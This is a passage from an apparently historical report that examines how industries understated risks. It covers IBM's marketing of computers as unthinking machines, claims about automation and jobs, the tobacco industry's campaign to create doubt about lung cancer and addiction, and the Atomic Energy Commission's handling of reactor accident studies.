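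The industry's promises to the public about jobs raise more doubt, because its salesmen were also promising rapid gains in office productivity to the executives who bought computers. Unless paperwork grew just as fast, those gains meant fewer clerks.

### IBM and machine intelligence

In the late 1950s IBM employed several pioneers of artificial intelligence. Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers, Alex Bernstein wrote one that played chess, and Herbert Gelernter worked on one that proved theorems in geometry. The *New York Times* and *Scientific American* covered the projects.

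The best-known account of IBM's reaction is in Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, which is quoted in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from NCCU, a university in Taiwan. Stockholders challenged T. J. Watson, IBM's president, to explain "the money being wasted on playing games", and sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too "psychologically threatening" to buy. The executives decided on a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". The campaign popularised the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's principle that a machine can do only what people tell it to do.

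The stockholders objected to waste, while the sales executives feared a backlash from customers who found the machines threatening. NCCU, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of artificial intelligence, reports that Watson had had enough and that IBM suspended the projects. If so, the stockholders' complaint would be enough to explain the decision. The sales executives' fear of frightening customers better explains the slogan.

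Accounts of the story also differ. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) gives what she calls "the usual story", which she first heard from Samuel. In it, Thomas Watson senior worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. NCCU identifies the Watson whom the stockholders challenged as his son, Thomas Watson junior. The father died in June 1956, before Bernstein's chess program was finished, so he cannot have been responding to the publicity about it.

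Rozek (2014) gives a more dramatic version in *As I See It*, claiming that orders for the IBM 701 computer "dried up" after a 1956 conference on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College, and that IBM announced it would suspend its research. Rozek gives no source, and IBM had already released the 701's successor, the 704, on which its researchers ran their game-playing programs. The more careful accounts appear to rest on people's memories rather than on IBM memos from the time.

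In 1983, IBM's research chief, Ralph Gomory, told McCorduck that the company had no bias against artificial intelligence. He said IBM had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition but had seen little potential in symbolic reasoning programs until a few years earlier. She later concluded that he was right to say IBM took the field seriously, "despite years of advertising to the contrary". She remembered full-page advertisements from about 1981 that assured the public computers were big dumb machines that could never think. She also learned that Gomory had called artificial intelligence the wave of the future in a talk about ten years before their conversation.

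Lovelace's principle was true of Samuel's checkers program in a narrow sense, since Samuel had written the instructions by which it learned. But the slogan that computers only follow orders was still misleading, and close to paltering, because a customer who heard it would hardly have guessed that one of IBM's computers was learning a game from experience.

### Snyder's 40,000 workers a week

John Snyder ran U.S. Industries, which made automation equipment, and had testified at the 1955 hearings. In the early 1960s he publicly disputed the reassurances others in his industry gave. The Detroit Free Press's *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet* (1965) describes him as one of the most widely quoted supporters of the view that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week.

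That would be about 2.1 million workers a year. If they had all stayed out of work, unemployment would have risen sharply, but it fell between 1961 and 1965. The figure could still have been a fair count of the jobs machines took over if most of the workers found other jobs. The newspaper reported that Snyder had no reliable statistics for it. Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz also had no meaningful statistics for the opposite claim, that automation created more jobs than it destroyed.

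A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is more credible than one that serves them. Snyder's warning partly qualifies, because it could have encouraged Congress to tax or restrict his products. But it may also have helped him sell them, since his customers were factory owners, and a machine that replaces many workers is attractive to someone who pays their wages. His willingness to contradict his industry is some evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to support his number.

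### Nine layoffs

In 1961 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 20 companies that had installed a large computer. The companies laid off nine of the about 2,800 employees affected. Yood, whose research Penn State describes, considers the figure a little misleading because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed.

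Cutting staff without dismissals, by not replacing people who leave, is called attrition. It spares the existing staff but leaves fewer openings for people looking for work. The nine layoffs do not include a school-leaver who would have become a clerk in 1958 but found no vacancy. Transfers can also hide a loss, since someone who keeps a job may lose the use of a skill or a chance of promotion.

Ensmenger nevertheless agrees that computers generally did not displace workers on a large scale in the 1950s and early 1960s, outside a few occupations. He finds that more of the resistance came from managers than from ordinary workers, because the new systems often affected managers' work most directly.

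The effect was small, and the public reassurance about jobs held up, partly because computers did less than their sellers had promised executives. Companies used most of the early machines for simple tasks such as payroll. *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, a history of the first business computers, describes how a promised "administrative revolution" became data processing, which combined new machines with existing punched-card equipment, staff and habits.

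Even a manager at an automated company could not easily tell how many jobs the machines had eliminated. Armer (1965), in *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology*, explained that a manager would have to run an experiment in which only automation changed. But a company that bought a computer in 1960 also had new products, new competitors and a changing number of customers.

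Armer was speaking to a national commission that Congress had created in 1964, after hearings by the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower (*Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). The commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, said that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It found that technological change had sped up, but not enough to make mass unemployment inevitable. It concluded that total unemployment depended mainly on overall demand for goods and services, while technology did more to determine which people, industries and places lost jobs.

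The commission still thought displaced workers needed help. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families. Its conclusions were close to those of Compton in 1938 and the subcommittee in 1955. Fairless's dismissal of the warnings as fraud would have given readers little idea of these conclusions.

### Who believed the reassurances

Many office workers did not believe their jobs were safe. Before buying a computer, a company usually sent in methods engineers to study what its clerks did and look for tasks to automate. Senior managers promised that nobody would lose a job, but, in Yood's words, "All the signs suggested otherwise." The promises mostly held, at least for layoffs, but staff could not have known that while engineers were timing their work.

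Computer makers lost more credibility with their customers, in their case for exaggerating benefits. By 1969 *Fortune* reported that businesses were "waking up to the fact that they were oversold" on computers. A 1968 survey found that only half of corporate users were convinced their investment had paid off. Ensmenger blames the disappointment partly on the makers and consultants and partly on companies' own data processing staff. The industry still grew by an average of 27 per cent a year in the 1960s.

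The arguments for leaded gasoline failed once Patterson had measured how much lead was natural, but no comparable finding overturned what the machine makers had said about total employment. IBM was still advertising that computers could not think some 20 years after the sales executives' campaign, which suggests that it thought the public still needed reassurance. It later reversed its position. In 2014 it announced a billion-dollar investment in machine intelligence, and its managers soon described the Watson system as a colleague.

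### Grades

| Question | Mass unemployment | Losses to particular workers | IBM and machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Not shown | Inferred | Inferred |
| Public statement | Documented | Inferred | Inferred |
| Fear of backlash | Inferred | Not shown | Inferred |

Jewett's speech shows that a leading promoter feared legislation in 1933, but not that this fear led him to say less about job losses. There is no evidence that he or Edsel Ford privately expected machines to cause lasting mass unemployment. The companies that studied their clerks' work before buying a computer had good reason to suspect that particular jobs would disappear. The evidence for what they told those clerks is Yood's later account, which contains no sign that fear of a public reaction shaped the promises.

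IBM comes closest to strategic understatement. Its researchers had built a machine that learned, its sales executives reportedly feared that such machines would drive customers away, and the company presented computers to the public as fast but stupid. That description understated what computers might become able to do, but McCorduck's accounts do not show whether anyone at IBM privately expected them to put large numbers of people out of work.

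## Cigarettes, 1953 to 2006

Unlike IBM, the cigarette companies left a full written record of their private worries, and lawsuits have put more than 47 million pages of their internal documents in public archives. Cigarettes were not a new technology in 1953, but this report includes them because the companies' method of understating harm is the best documented, and the record of how it came to light is the fullest. Cigarette companies have also become the standard comparison for other industries, and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook, have compared their own company to them.

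### The evidence by the end of 1953

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* notes. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham compared 605 men who had lung cancer with men in hospital for other reasons. Of the cancer patients, 96.5 per cent had smoked at least moderately heavily, compared with 73.7 per cent of the others.

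The same year in Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 other patients. Only 2 of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. That makes the odds of having lung cancer about 14 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers.

Studies like these leave open the possibility that smokers differ from other people in some way that causes both smoking and the disease. In December 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger published an experiment that avoided this problem. They painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and 44 per cent of the mice developed skin cancer. A sceptic could still object that mouse skin is different from the human lung, but now had to explain away two very different kinds of evidence.

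### John Hill's advice

That month the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. They hired Hill & Knowlton, the most influential public relations firm in the country. Its head, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s, according to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (2007).

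Hill distrusted advertising because everyone knows that advertisers have something to sell. He also thought it short-sighted to attack researchers personally or simply declare cigarettes safe. Scientists were seen as impartial, so he wanted the industry to take control of the science of smoking and health. His staff looked for scientists who doubted the link with cancer, criticised statistical methods or had another theory of the disease's cause. Many such scientists existed, and they believed what they said. A smoker who thought that experts disagreed had a reason to keep smoking, so the companies did not have to prove these scientists right.

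The companies also had to stop competing over safety, because a company that advertised a safer brand would imply that the others were dangerous. The temptation to compete was strong. One research director imagined being first with a "cancer-free cigarette" and added, "What we could do to competition." The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), an appeal ruling that summarises the evidence from a later trial, quotes the public relations firm's planning memo, under which no company would claim that a filter or anything else made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

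Industry-funded research predated Hill. Ethyl had paid for Robert Kehoe's work on lead for decades, and the sugar industry had set up a research foundation in 1943. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that the sugar industry invented many of the methods that cigarette makers later used. At least one person worked for both industries. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the cigarette companies' new research committee hired Robert Hockett, the sugar foundation's first scientific director, in 1954. He could have brought the methods with him, but his hiring doesn't show how much he taught his new employers. The cigarette makers' version was unusual because rival companies agreed on one position and held it for more than forty years.

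### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it they said that distinguished authorities saw "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they made three promises:

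- to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business"
- to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health"
- to cooperate closely with the people responsible for protecting public health

Hill's campaign opened with an advertisement for a research programme instead of a brand. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, would give grants to scientists, but it also had a publicity role. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, quoting the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, reports that the committee sent a booklet on the "cigarette controversy" to 176,800 doctors and another 15,000 copies to journalists and members of Congress. A poll two years later found that neither the press nor the public was reacting with "any noticeable fear or alarm".

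Some of the executives may have believed the advertisement. A lawyer who had represented the industry said that many officials in 1953 thought the charges were unsubstantiated and that research would eventually disprove them. When the government sued decades later, the companies argued that their pledges had not been false when they made them. This defence is plausible for January 1954, a few weeks after the mouse experiment, but much harder to accept for later years, because the companies' own scientists kept reporting the opposite.

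### Private and public statements

| Date | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Claude Teague, a Reynolds chemist, reviews 78 papers and finds that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | Reynolds signs the Frank Statement |
| 1957–58 | A British American Tobacco scientist tours North America and reports that all but one of the people he met believe smoking causes lung cancer | A Philip Morris executive says there is "not one shred of conclusive evidence" |
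| 1961 | Philip Morris's laboratory reports 42 carcinogens in smoke | The Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobby group, says recent findings "weaken rather than support" the case against smoking |
| 1962–63 | Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds chemist, calls the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | Reynolds tells a schoolteacher that medical science has not established a direct causal link with any disease |
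| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist writes that the habit "can never be safe" | A Philip Morris publication says cigarettes "have never been proven unsafe" |

Some of these pairs match one company's scientist with another company's spokesman, so they don't prove that the spokesman knew. The two Reynolds pairs are better evidence that a company's private and public statements differed, but Teague was a young chemist in 1953, and his review alone cannot show what the company's president believed.

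Later documents came from more senior people. In November 1961 Helmut Wakeham sent the list of 42 carcinogens to Philip Morris's research and development committee. According to the historian Richard Kluger, Wakeham acknowledged in his memo that the company could and should modify its product. Wakeham also qualified the list by noting that the laboratory had found some of the compounds only in trace amounts.

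In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "nicotine is addictive", according to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. The memo advised the company on how to respond to the Surgeon General's coming report on smoking, so this was known among the people who decided what the company would say. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

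The "Doubt is our product" memo is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests that Brown & Williamson privately believed smoking was harmful. Its author, probably a marketing supervisor at the company named Robert Pittman, proposed in 1969 to put arguments about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements. He called doubt the best way of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. But SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the project's objectives from an adjacent document, and the first was to remove "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer" from millions of minds. The marketing staff either believed that the conviction was false or wrote as if they did. Their proposal therefore proves that they planned to create doubt, but Yeaman's memo is better proof that the company knew more than it admitted. Brown & Williamson later tested advertisements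 of this kind for its Kool brand.

The companies also misled smokers about low-tar cigarettes. By the late 1960s and early 1970s they knew that smokers who switched to these brands tended to make up for the missing nicotine. These smokers puffed more often, inhaled more deeply, covered the ventilation holes with their fingers or smoked more cigarettes, and so took in more tar than the advertised figures implied. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that the companies had for some time understood this better than regulators did, while they promoted the brands as "health reassurance". A smoker who was thinking of quitting could switch brands instead and get no health benefit.

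### What the companies feared

In 1953, Hill & Knowlton's planners described their task as restoring confidence. They wanted to free millions of Americans from the "guilty fear" they would feel whenever they lit a cigarette. They worried that customers would react to the news about cancer by smoking less.

By the late 1960s the industry was worried about Congress as well. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought*, an industry text from that period, counted more than 13 bills to restrict cigarette sales or advertising. It also reported that sales seemed to be falling in some areas. A distributor complained, "People are believing the wild statistical claims."

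The industry's third fear was lawsuits. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced the first studies of leaked Brown & Williamson papers, describes strategies for avoiding product liability cases. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how lawyers helped choose which outside research the industry would fund.

In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote that the industry had used a single strategy for nearly twenty years to defend itself in litigation, politics and public opinion, as SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* records. The strategy was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wrote that it had won important battles, but that public opinion was getting worse. This concerned him because public opinion shaped the beliefs of "judges, juries, elected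 officials and government employees", as quoted in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*. He proposed giving the public other explanations for lung cancer, such as that smokers were a different kind of person from non-smokers.

All of these were fears of backlash, but that term can suggest that a company expects people to overreact, as General Motors did when it worried about scare headlines before the Bureau of Mines had any results. By the 1960s the cigarette companies had good evidence that their product killed people. A smoker who quit after learning what Rodgman or Wakeham had written would have been acting sensibly, and the companies wanted to prevent that too.

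### How far the companies kept their promises

In 1954, Philip Morris vice president George Weissman said that if the company had any thought that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow." His promise resembled Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline. Another vice president repeated the promise in 1972, but the company kept selling cigarettes.

The research committee funded scientists, but much of their work had little to do with smoking. Its scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. He considered such studies a waste of time because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He also refused to fund animal experiments, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology (the study of disease across populations), although these two kinds of evidence had caused the crisis. In a 1989 survey, only one in six scientists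 with grants said their research helped to explain the relationship between smoking and health.

The companies had picked the committee's scientific advisers, and none of the original members was known to favour the view that cigarettes caused disease. But most of the scientists the council funded already believed, or came to believe, that smoking caused serious and often fatal illnesses. The council never acknowledged this in its four decades.

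In a 1955 television interview, Little promised that if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the committee would publish the finding immediately. Seven years later Rodgman wrote that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material the company might patent. Reynolds was therefore partly keeping secrets from competitors, but that doesn't explain why it withheld the results on carcinogens.

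Tobacco companies also failed to keep their promise to work with health officials. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a major British tobacco company. Companies knew that voluntary codes on marketing and labels did not work, but promoted them to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

Lawyers suing the industry selected many of the best-known documents, including a set of 116 that Connecticut's lawyers compiled under the title "Statement of Defendants' Misrepresentations". Such a collection will leave out memos by employees who sincerely doubted the link. The later federal trial is a better test because the companies could present their own evidence. It lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits and live testimony from 84 witnesses.

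### From a stolen box to a racketeering verdict

The companies kept most of this secret until the 1990s. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole copies of the company's documents. Two lawyers passed them to Congress. In 1994 a sender using the name "Mr. Butts" also delivered a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The first scholarly papers on the documents appeared in 1995.

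Liggett, one of the smaller manufacturers, broke with the others by admitting that smoking was addictive and caused cancer. It also helped state and federal lawyers with their cases against the other companies. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years and to open their files. UCSF, the university where Glantz worked, now runs a searchable archive of the files.

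The federal government sued tobacco companies in September 1999 under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. Some of the evidence was lost, and in 2004 the court found that eleven Philip Morris executives had broken an order to preserve documents. It fined the company $2.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

Judge Gladys Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, low-tar cigarettes, marketing to young people and secondhand smoke. She also found that they had suppressed research and documents to hide the truth from the public and limit their liability in court. Mooney's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her conclusion that the companies had known many of the facts "for at least 50 years or more". Kessler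 said lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" at every stage.

Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back workable designs for less hazardous cigarettes. An earlier appeal ruling prevented her from making them give up past profits, which is why the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the verdict a largely moral victory. The legal website FindLaw reported that tobacco shares rose to new highs. The appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, but the corrections she had ordered the companies to publish did not begin appearing in newspapers and on television until 2017.

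### How long it worked

In January 1954, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In September 1999, 92 per cent did. Cigarette companies spent those 45 years denying it, so the answers are an indirect measure of how many people still believed them.

Smokers doubted longest that cigarettes were harmful, and they had the most reason to welcome doubt. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know. Total cigarette sales in the United States did not peak until 1981, 27 years after the Frank Statement. Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, but none collected damages in the next forty years.

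The companies therefore lost public support long before they began losing in court. Panzer was already describing the decline in public opinion in 1972, when the companies were still winning cases with the strategy. Individual smokers eventually won large sums. HHS, the US health department, records that a $79.5 million award against Philip Morris became final in 2009.

By then the companies had trouble getting credit for telling the truth. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking caused lung cancer. Four months later, it told the financial regulator in a letter that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness. In a national poll in 2001, nearly 60 per cent of smokers agreed that cigarette companies "still do not believe that smoking can cause cancer". Many of them may not have heard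 about the change, and any who had read Philip Morris's letter would have had reason to answer as they did.

### Grades

| Question | Lung cancer, January 1954 | Lung cancer, from the early 1960s | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Inferred | Documented | Documented |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Fear of backlash | Documented | Documented | Inferred |

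Some of the men who signed the Frank Statement might have been sincerely mistaken. Teague's review proves that there was suspicion inside Reynolds, but nobody has shown that it reached the company's president before the advertisement ran. From the early 1960s, the evidence of strategic understatement is stronger than for leaded exhaust or IBM's computers, because research managers and a chief lawyer had acknowledged the harm in writing while the industry went on denying it. The grade for fear of backlash over addiction is lower because it rests on Kessler's finding, decades after the decisions, about why the companies hid their research.

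## Nuclear power, 1954 to 2012

The American nuclear industry had less to fear from the government than cigarette makers did, because its regulator was also its chief promoter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The AEC was already responsible for developing and testing nuclear weapons.

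In February 1955 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told the commissioners that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible", as Mazuzan and Walker (1984) report in *Controlling the Atom*. The agency kept its staff's safety analysis of each proposed reactor internal, and the commissioners decided on licences in private.

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat. The splitting leaves radioactive fragments, called fission products, which keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If the cooling water escapes through a broken pipe and nothing replaces it, this heat can melt the core. A steel vessel holds the core, and a concrete shell called the containment surrounds the vessel. A melted core becomes a public disaster only if large amounts of fission products get through both.

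### An insurance problem

Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told Congress in 1954 that an accident could do more damage than a company was worth. He asked the government to cover losses beyond what private insurers would pay after "the kind of catastrophe that we hope will never come". Insurance executives who studied the AEC's records thought a catastrophe unlikely but potentially worse than anything then known in industry. Insurers eventually offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, four times as much as they had ever offered any other American industry.

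In 1955 Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the joint congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, said that industrial groups that had "beat tom-toms" for private nuclear power were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

The committee asked the AEC how bad an accident could be, and scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed a reactor that produced 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, stood about 30 miles from a major city and had been running for 180 days. In the worst of its three cases, half the fission products escaped into the air. That accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and do between $500,000 and $7 billion of damage, depending largely on the weather.

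The scientists could not say how likely a major release was. Reactors had a remarkable safety record, but it was short. Nobody had the figures needed to calculate the risk by multiplying the chances of separate failures. The scientists therefore relied on expert opinion, and some experts refused to give a number because it would suggest knowledge they lacked. Those who did answer put the chance at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The scientists warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

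The AEC published all this, including the doubts. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which private and government cover totalled $560 million, or 8 per cent of the worst-case damage. Victims would have to ask Congress for anything more. The AEC had originally wanted unlimited cover. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, had suggested $500 million for the government's share because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

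John Saylor, a congressman from a coal-mining district, later argued that if reactors were as safe as the industry insisted, taxpayers had no reason to insure them. But a company could believe its own reassurances and still refuse to build without insurance, so the refusal is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A $7 billion loss with a one-in-a-million chance each year costs an average of only $7,000 a year, but no company could have paid for the loss itself. The need for insurance also led the industry to discuss catastrophe more openly than it otherwise might have. It made its case in open hearings, where McCune said in 1957 that General Electric would stop work on a reactor near Chicago unless the law passed.

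### Why the update was worse

The secrecy began with the next study. In 1964 Holifield casually asked Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, whether the agency would update WASH-740 before Congress considered renewing the law, and Ramey said yes. Some of the AEC officials overseeing the work expected a more comforting result, since engineers had learned a good deal about reactors in seven years.

The result was worse mainly because reactors had grown. The Brookhaven team modelled one that produced 1,000 megawatts, at least five times as much as the reactor in the 1957 study. A larger core holds more fission products. The team also assumed that the safety equipment failed and the containment had a large hole. AEC officials asked the team to take recent improvements into account, but the project's leader, Kenneth Downes, replied that these were unproven or insignificant, or might themselves fail.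 David Okrent, a safety adviser on the steering committee, complained that his colleagues "secretly hope some other group will supply optimistic probabilities", according to Walker.

The AEC did hire another group, the Planning Research Corporation, which tried two methods. The first relied on experience. American reactors of various types had run for a total of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. If the true chance of one had been 1 in 500 per reactor-year, the odds of such a clean record would have been about 5 per cent:

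(1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05

This matches the firm's conclusion, which it held with 95 per cent certainty, that the chance was no higher than 1 in 500. The true figure could have been far lower, but 1,500 years of records were too few to show it. Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that at the upper limit, a country with 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year.

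The second method combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of reactor systems. It put the chance of an accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Wellock writes that even at the pessimistic end, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, because the first was too loose to reassure anyone and the second was implausibly low.

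Clifford Beck, who led the study for the AEC, still drafted a chapter on probability, in which he argued that a catastrophe had become less likely since 1957. He also recorded hundreds of minor incidents at reactors, including several cases of cracks and corrosion that could have led to serious accidents. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to Congress in June 1965 and repeated Beck's conclusion that major accidents were "still more remote", but did not mention the cracks.

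### Keeping it quiet

The AEC published a frightening worst case in WASH-740 in 1957 but hid the one in its 1965 update. Between those years, local campaigns fought proposed reactors in New York City and California. Nuclear engineers felt that WASH-740 had hurt them. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society in February 1965, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the update because people so often quoted the original out of context. Walker notes, however, that the local campaigners had rarely mentioned the report.

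After reporters for the trade journal *Nucleonics* got Brookhaven scientists to admit that the update existed, Ramey persuaded the editors to print nothing about it. That spring the AEC also reached an unwritten truce with the coal lobby. AEC representatives would stop attacking coal plants for polluting the air, and the coal industry would stop attacking nuclear power on safety. Cigarette companies had also agreed not to compete over safety, but this agreement was between two rival industries. Walker could not establish whether the AEC had the update in mind when it made the deal.

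Beck told his steering committee that the update had "not in fact, been completed", which was true only because the AEC had decided not to finish it. Commissioner John Palfrey had told the campaigner David Pesonen that no new report existed. In October 1965 Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing one. When people asked about the article, the AEC repeated Palfrey's answer.

### What the officials believed

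Critics of nuclear power and the government's historians largely agree about why the AEC hid the update. The anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007) attributes the secrecy to fear that the results would increase public opposition to new reactors. Walker found that the commissioners feared the figures would slow the industry's growth.

Ford and Walker disagree about what the officials thought of the danger. Ford, in *The cult of the atom*, describes an agency that had frightening evidence, pressed its experts to keep quiet and gambled that they would solve the problems in time. Walker describes officials who thought the worst case extremely unlikely and expected opponents to cite the possible damage without saying how unlikely it was.

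Both writers had a stake in the subject. Walker worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, though he says the agency gave him full access and did not interfere. Daniel Ford had spent years fighting the AEC as a member of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He drew on files obtained through hundreds of freedom of information requests.

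The documents Walker quotes support his view that officials in 1965 believed a dangerous accident was unlikely. Beck called the likelihood "exceedingly low" in an internal draft as well as in public. But it was still dishonest to hide how much damage an accident could do. Palfrey's denial that a report existed cannot have been an honest mistake, since he had read the drafts and argued for publishing them.

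Walker thinks engineers lost little from the secrecy, because the update contained no major technical discovery. The public lost more, because the AEC was considering reactors close to cities, and people who lived there might have judged a small chance of an enormous disaster differently from the officials promoting the plants.

### The emergency cooling tests

Until 1966, engineers counted on the containment to hold even if the core melted. That year, the AEC's advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that "we could no longer argue" then that the damage described in WASH-740 was impossible. Safety now depended on preventing a meltdown, which meant relying on the emergency system to flood the core if it lost its cooling water.

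In late 1970 AEC contractors in Idaho tested this idea on a small model. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter written while the dispute was still under way, reports that escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had drained the model. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail. But computer programs had predicted that the water would reach the core, and the AEC relied on similar programs to judge real reactors.

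The agency told Congress about the results. In May 1971 an AEC official, George Kavanagh, used them to request more research money, and admitted that the agency might not have got permission to ask if they had been less worrying. The results helped the agency's case for funding but threatened to delay licensing, and each month's delay in starting a reactor cost its owner millions of dollars. By the end of June the AEC had adopted interim safety rules that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet.

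That month the AEC also cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge in which fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the new rules. William Cottrell, who directed the laboratory's safety research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" that loses its coolant. Cottrell did not oppose nuclear power. Seven years earlier he had criticised the Brookhaven update for ignoring Oak Ridge results that made accidents look less severe.

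The Union of Concerned Scientists publicised the Idaho tests in July 1971, and two national television networks reported them the same evening. At AEC hearings the following year, Ford said he had been astonished by how many of the agency's own laboratory scientists shared his group's doubts. In Time's summary, the AEC's public position was that reactors had so many backup devices that any conceivable accident "simply could not occur". If that summary was fair, the AEC was claiming more certainty than Seaborg had in 1965, although it had less reason to.

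### The Reactor Safety Study

Time magazine wrote that the figures in WASH-740 had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who became the AEC's chairman, called the study an "albatross around our necks". In 1972 the agency recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a serious accident, which the study had left out. Thomas Murley, a staff member, wrote in his notes that the AEC's general manager hoped Rasmussen would "bury" the 1957 study. Ramey said of any casualty estimate, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He did not want one until Rasmussen had shown that accidents were unlikely.

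Rasmussen's team used fault trees, in which an analyst starts with a failure, such as no emergency water reaching the core, and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and lost power that could cause it. Suppose a system has two pumps, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if both depend on a cable that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the cable is the greater danger, and adding a third pump on the same cable will barely help.

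While this work was starting, the old update became public. Wellock writes that Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue for it, and the AEC's leaders decided they had no choice but to release it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* says someone leaked the report to the group in 1973, while Nuclear Monitor credits the group's freedom of information request. By all three accounts, the AEC did not release the report voluntarily. The public learned eight years late that a worst-case accident might kill 45,000 people. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives an estimate of 100,000 injuries.

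Rasmussen helped the AEC respond. In May 1973 he had given the commissioners a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was one in a million per year. Wellock calls the estimate "more judgment than method", because Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work. In September he told Congress that the worst-case figures in WASH-740 were "far from reality" and that he expected his own report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC was already citing the unfinished study in its environmental statements for new reactors.

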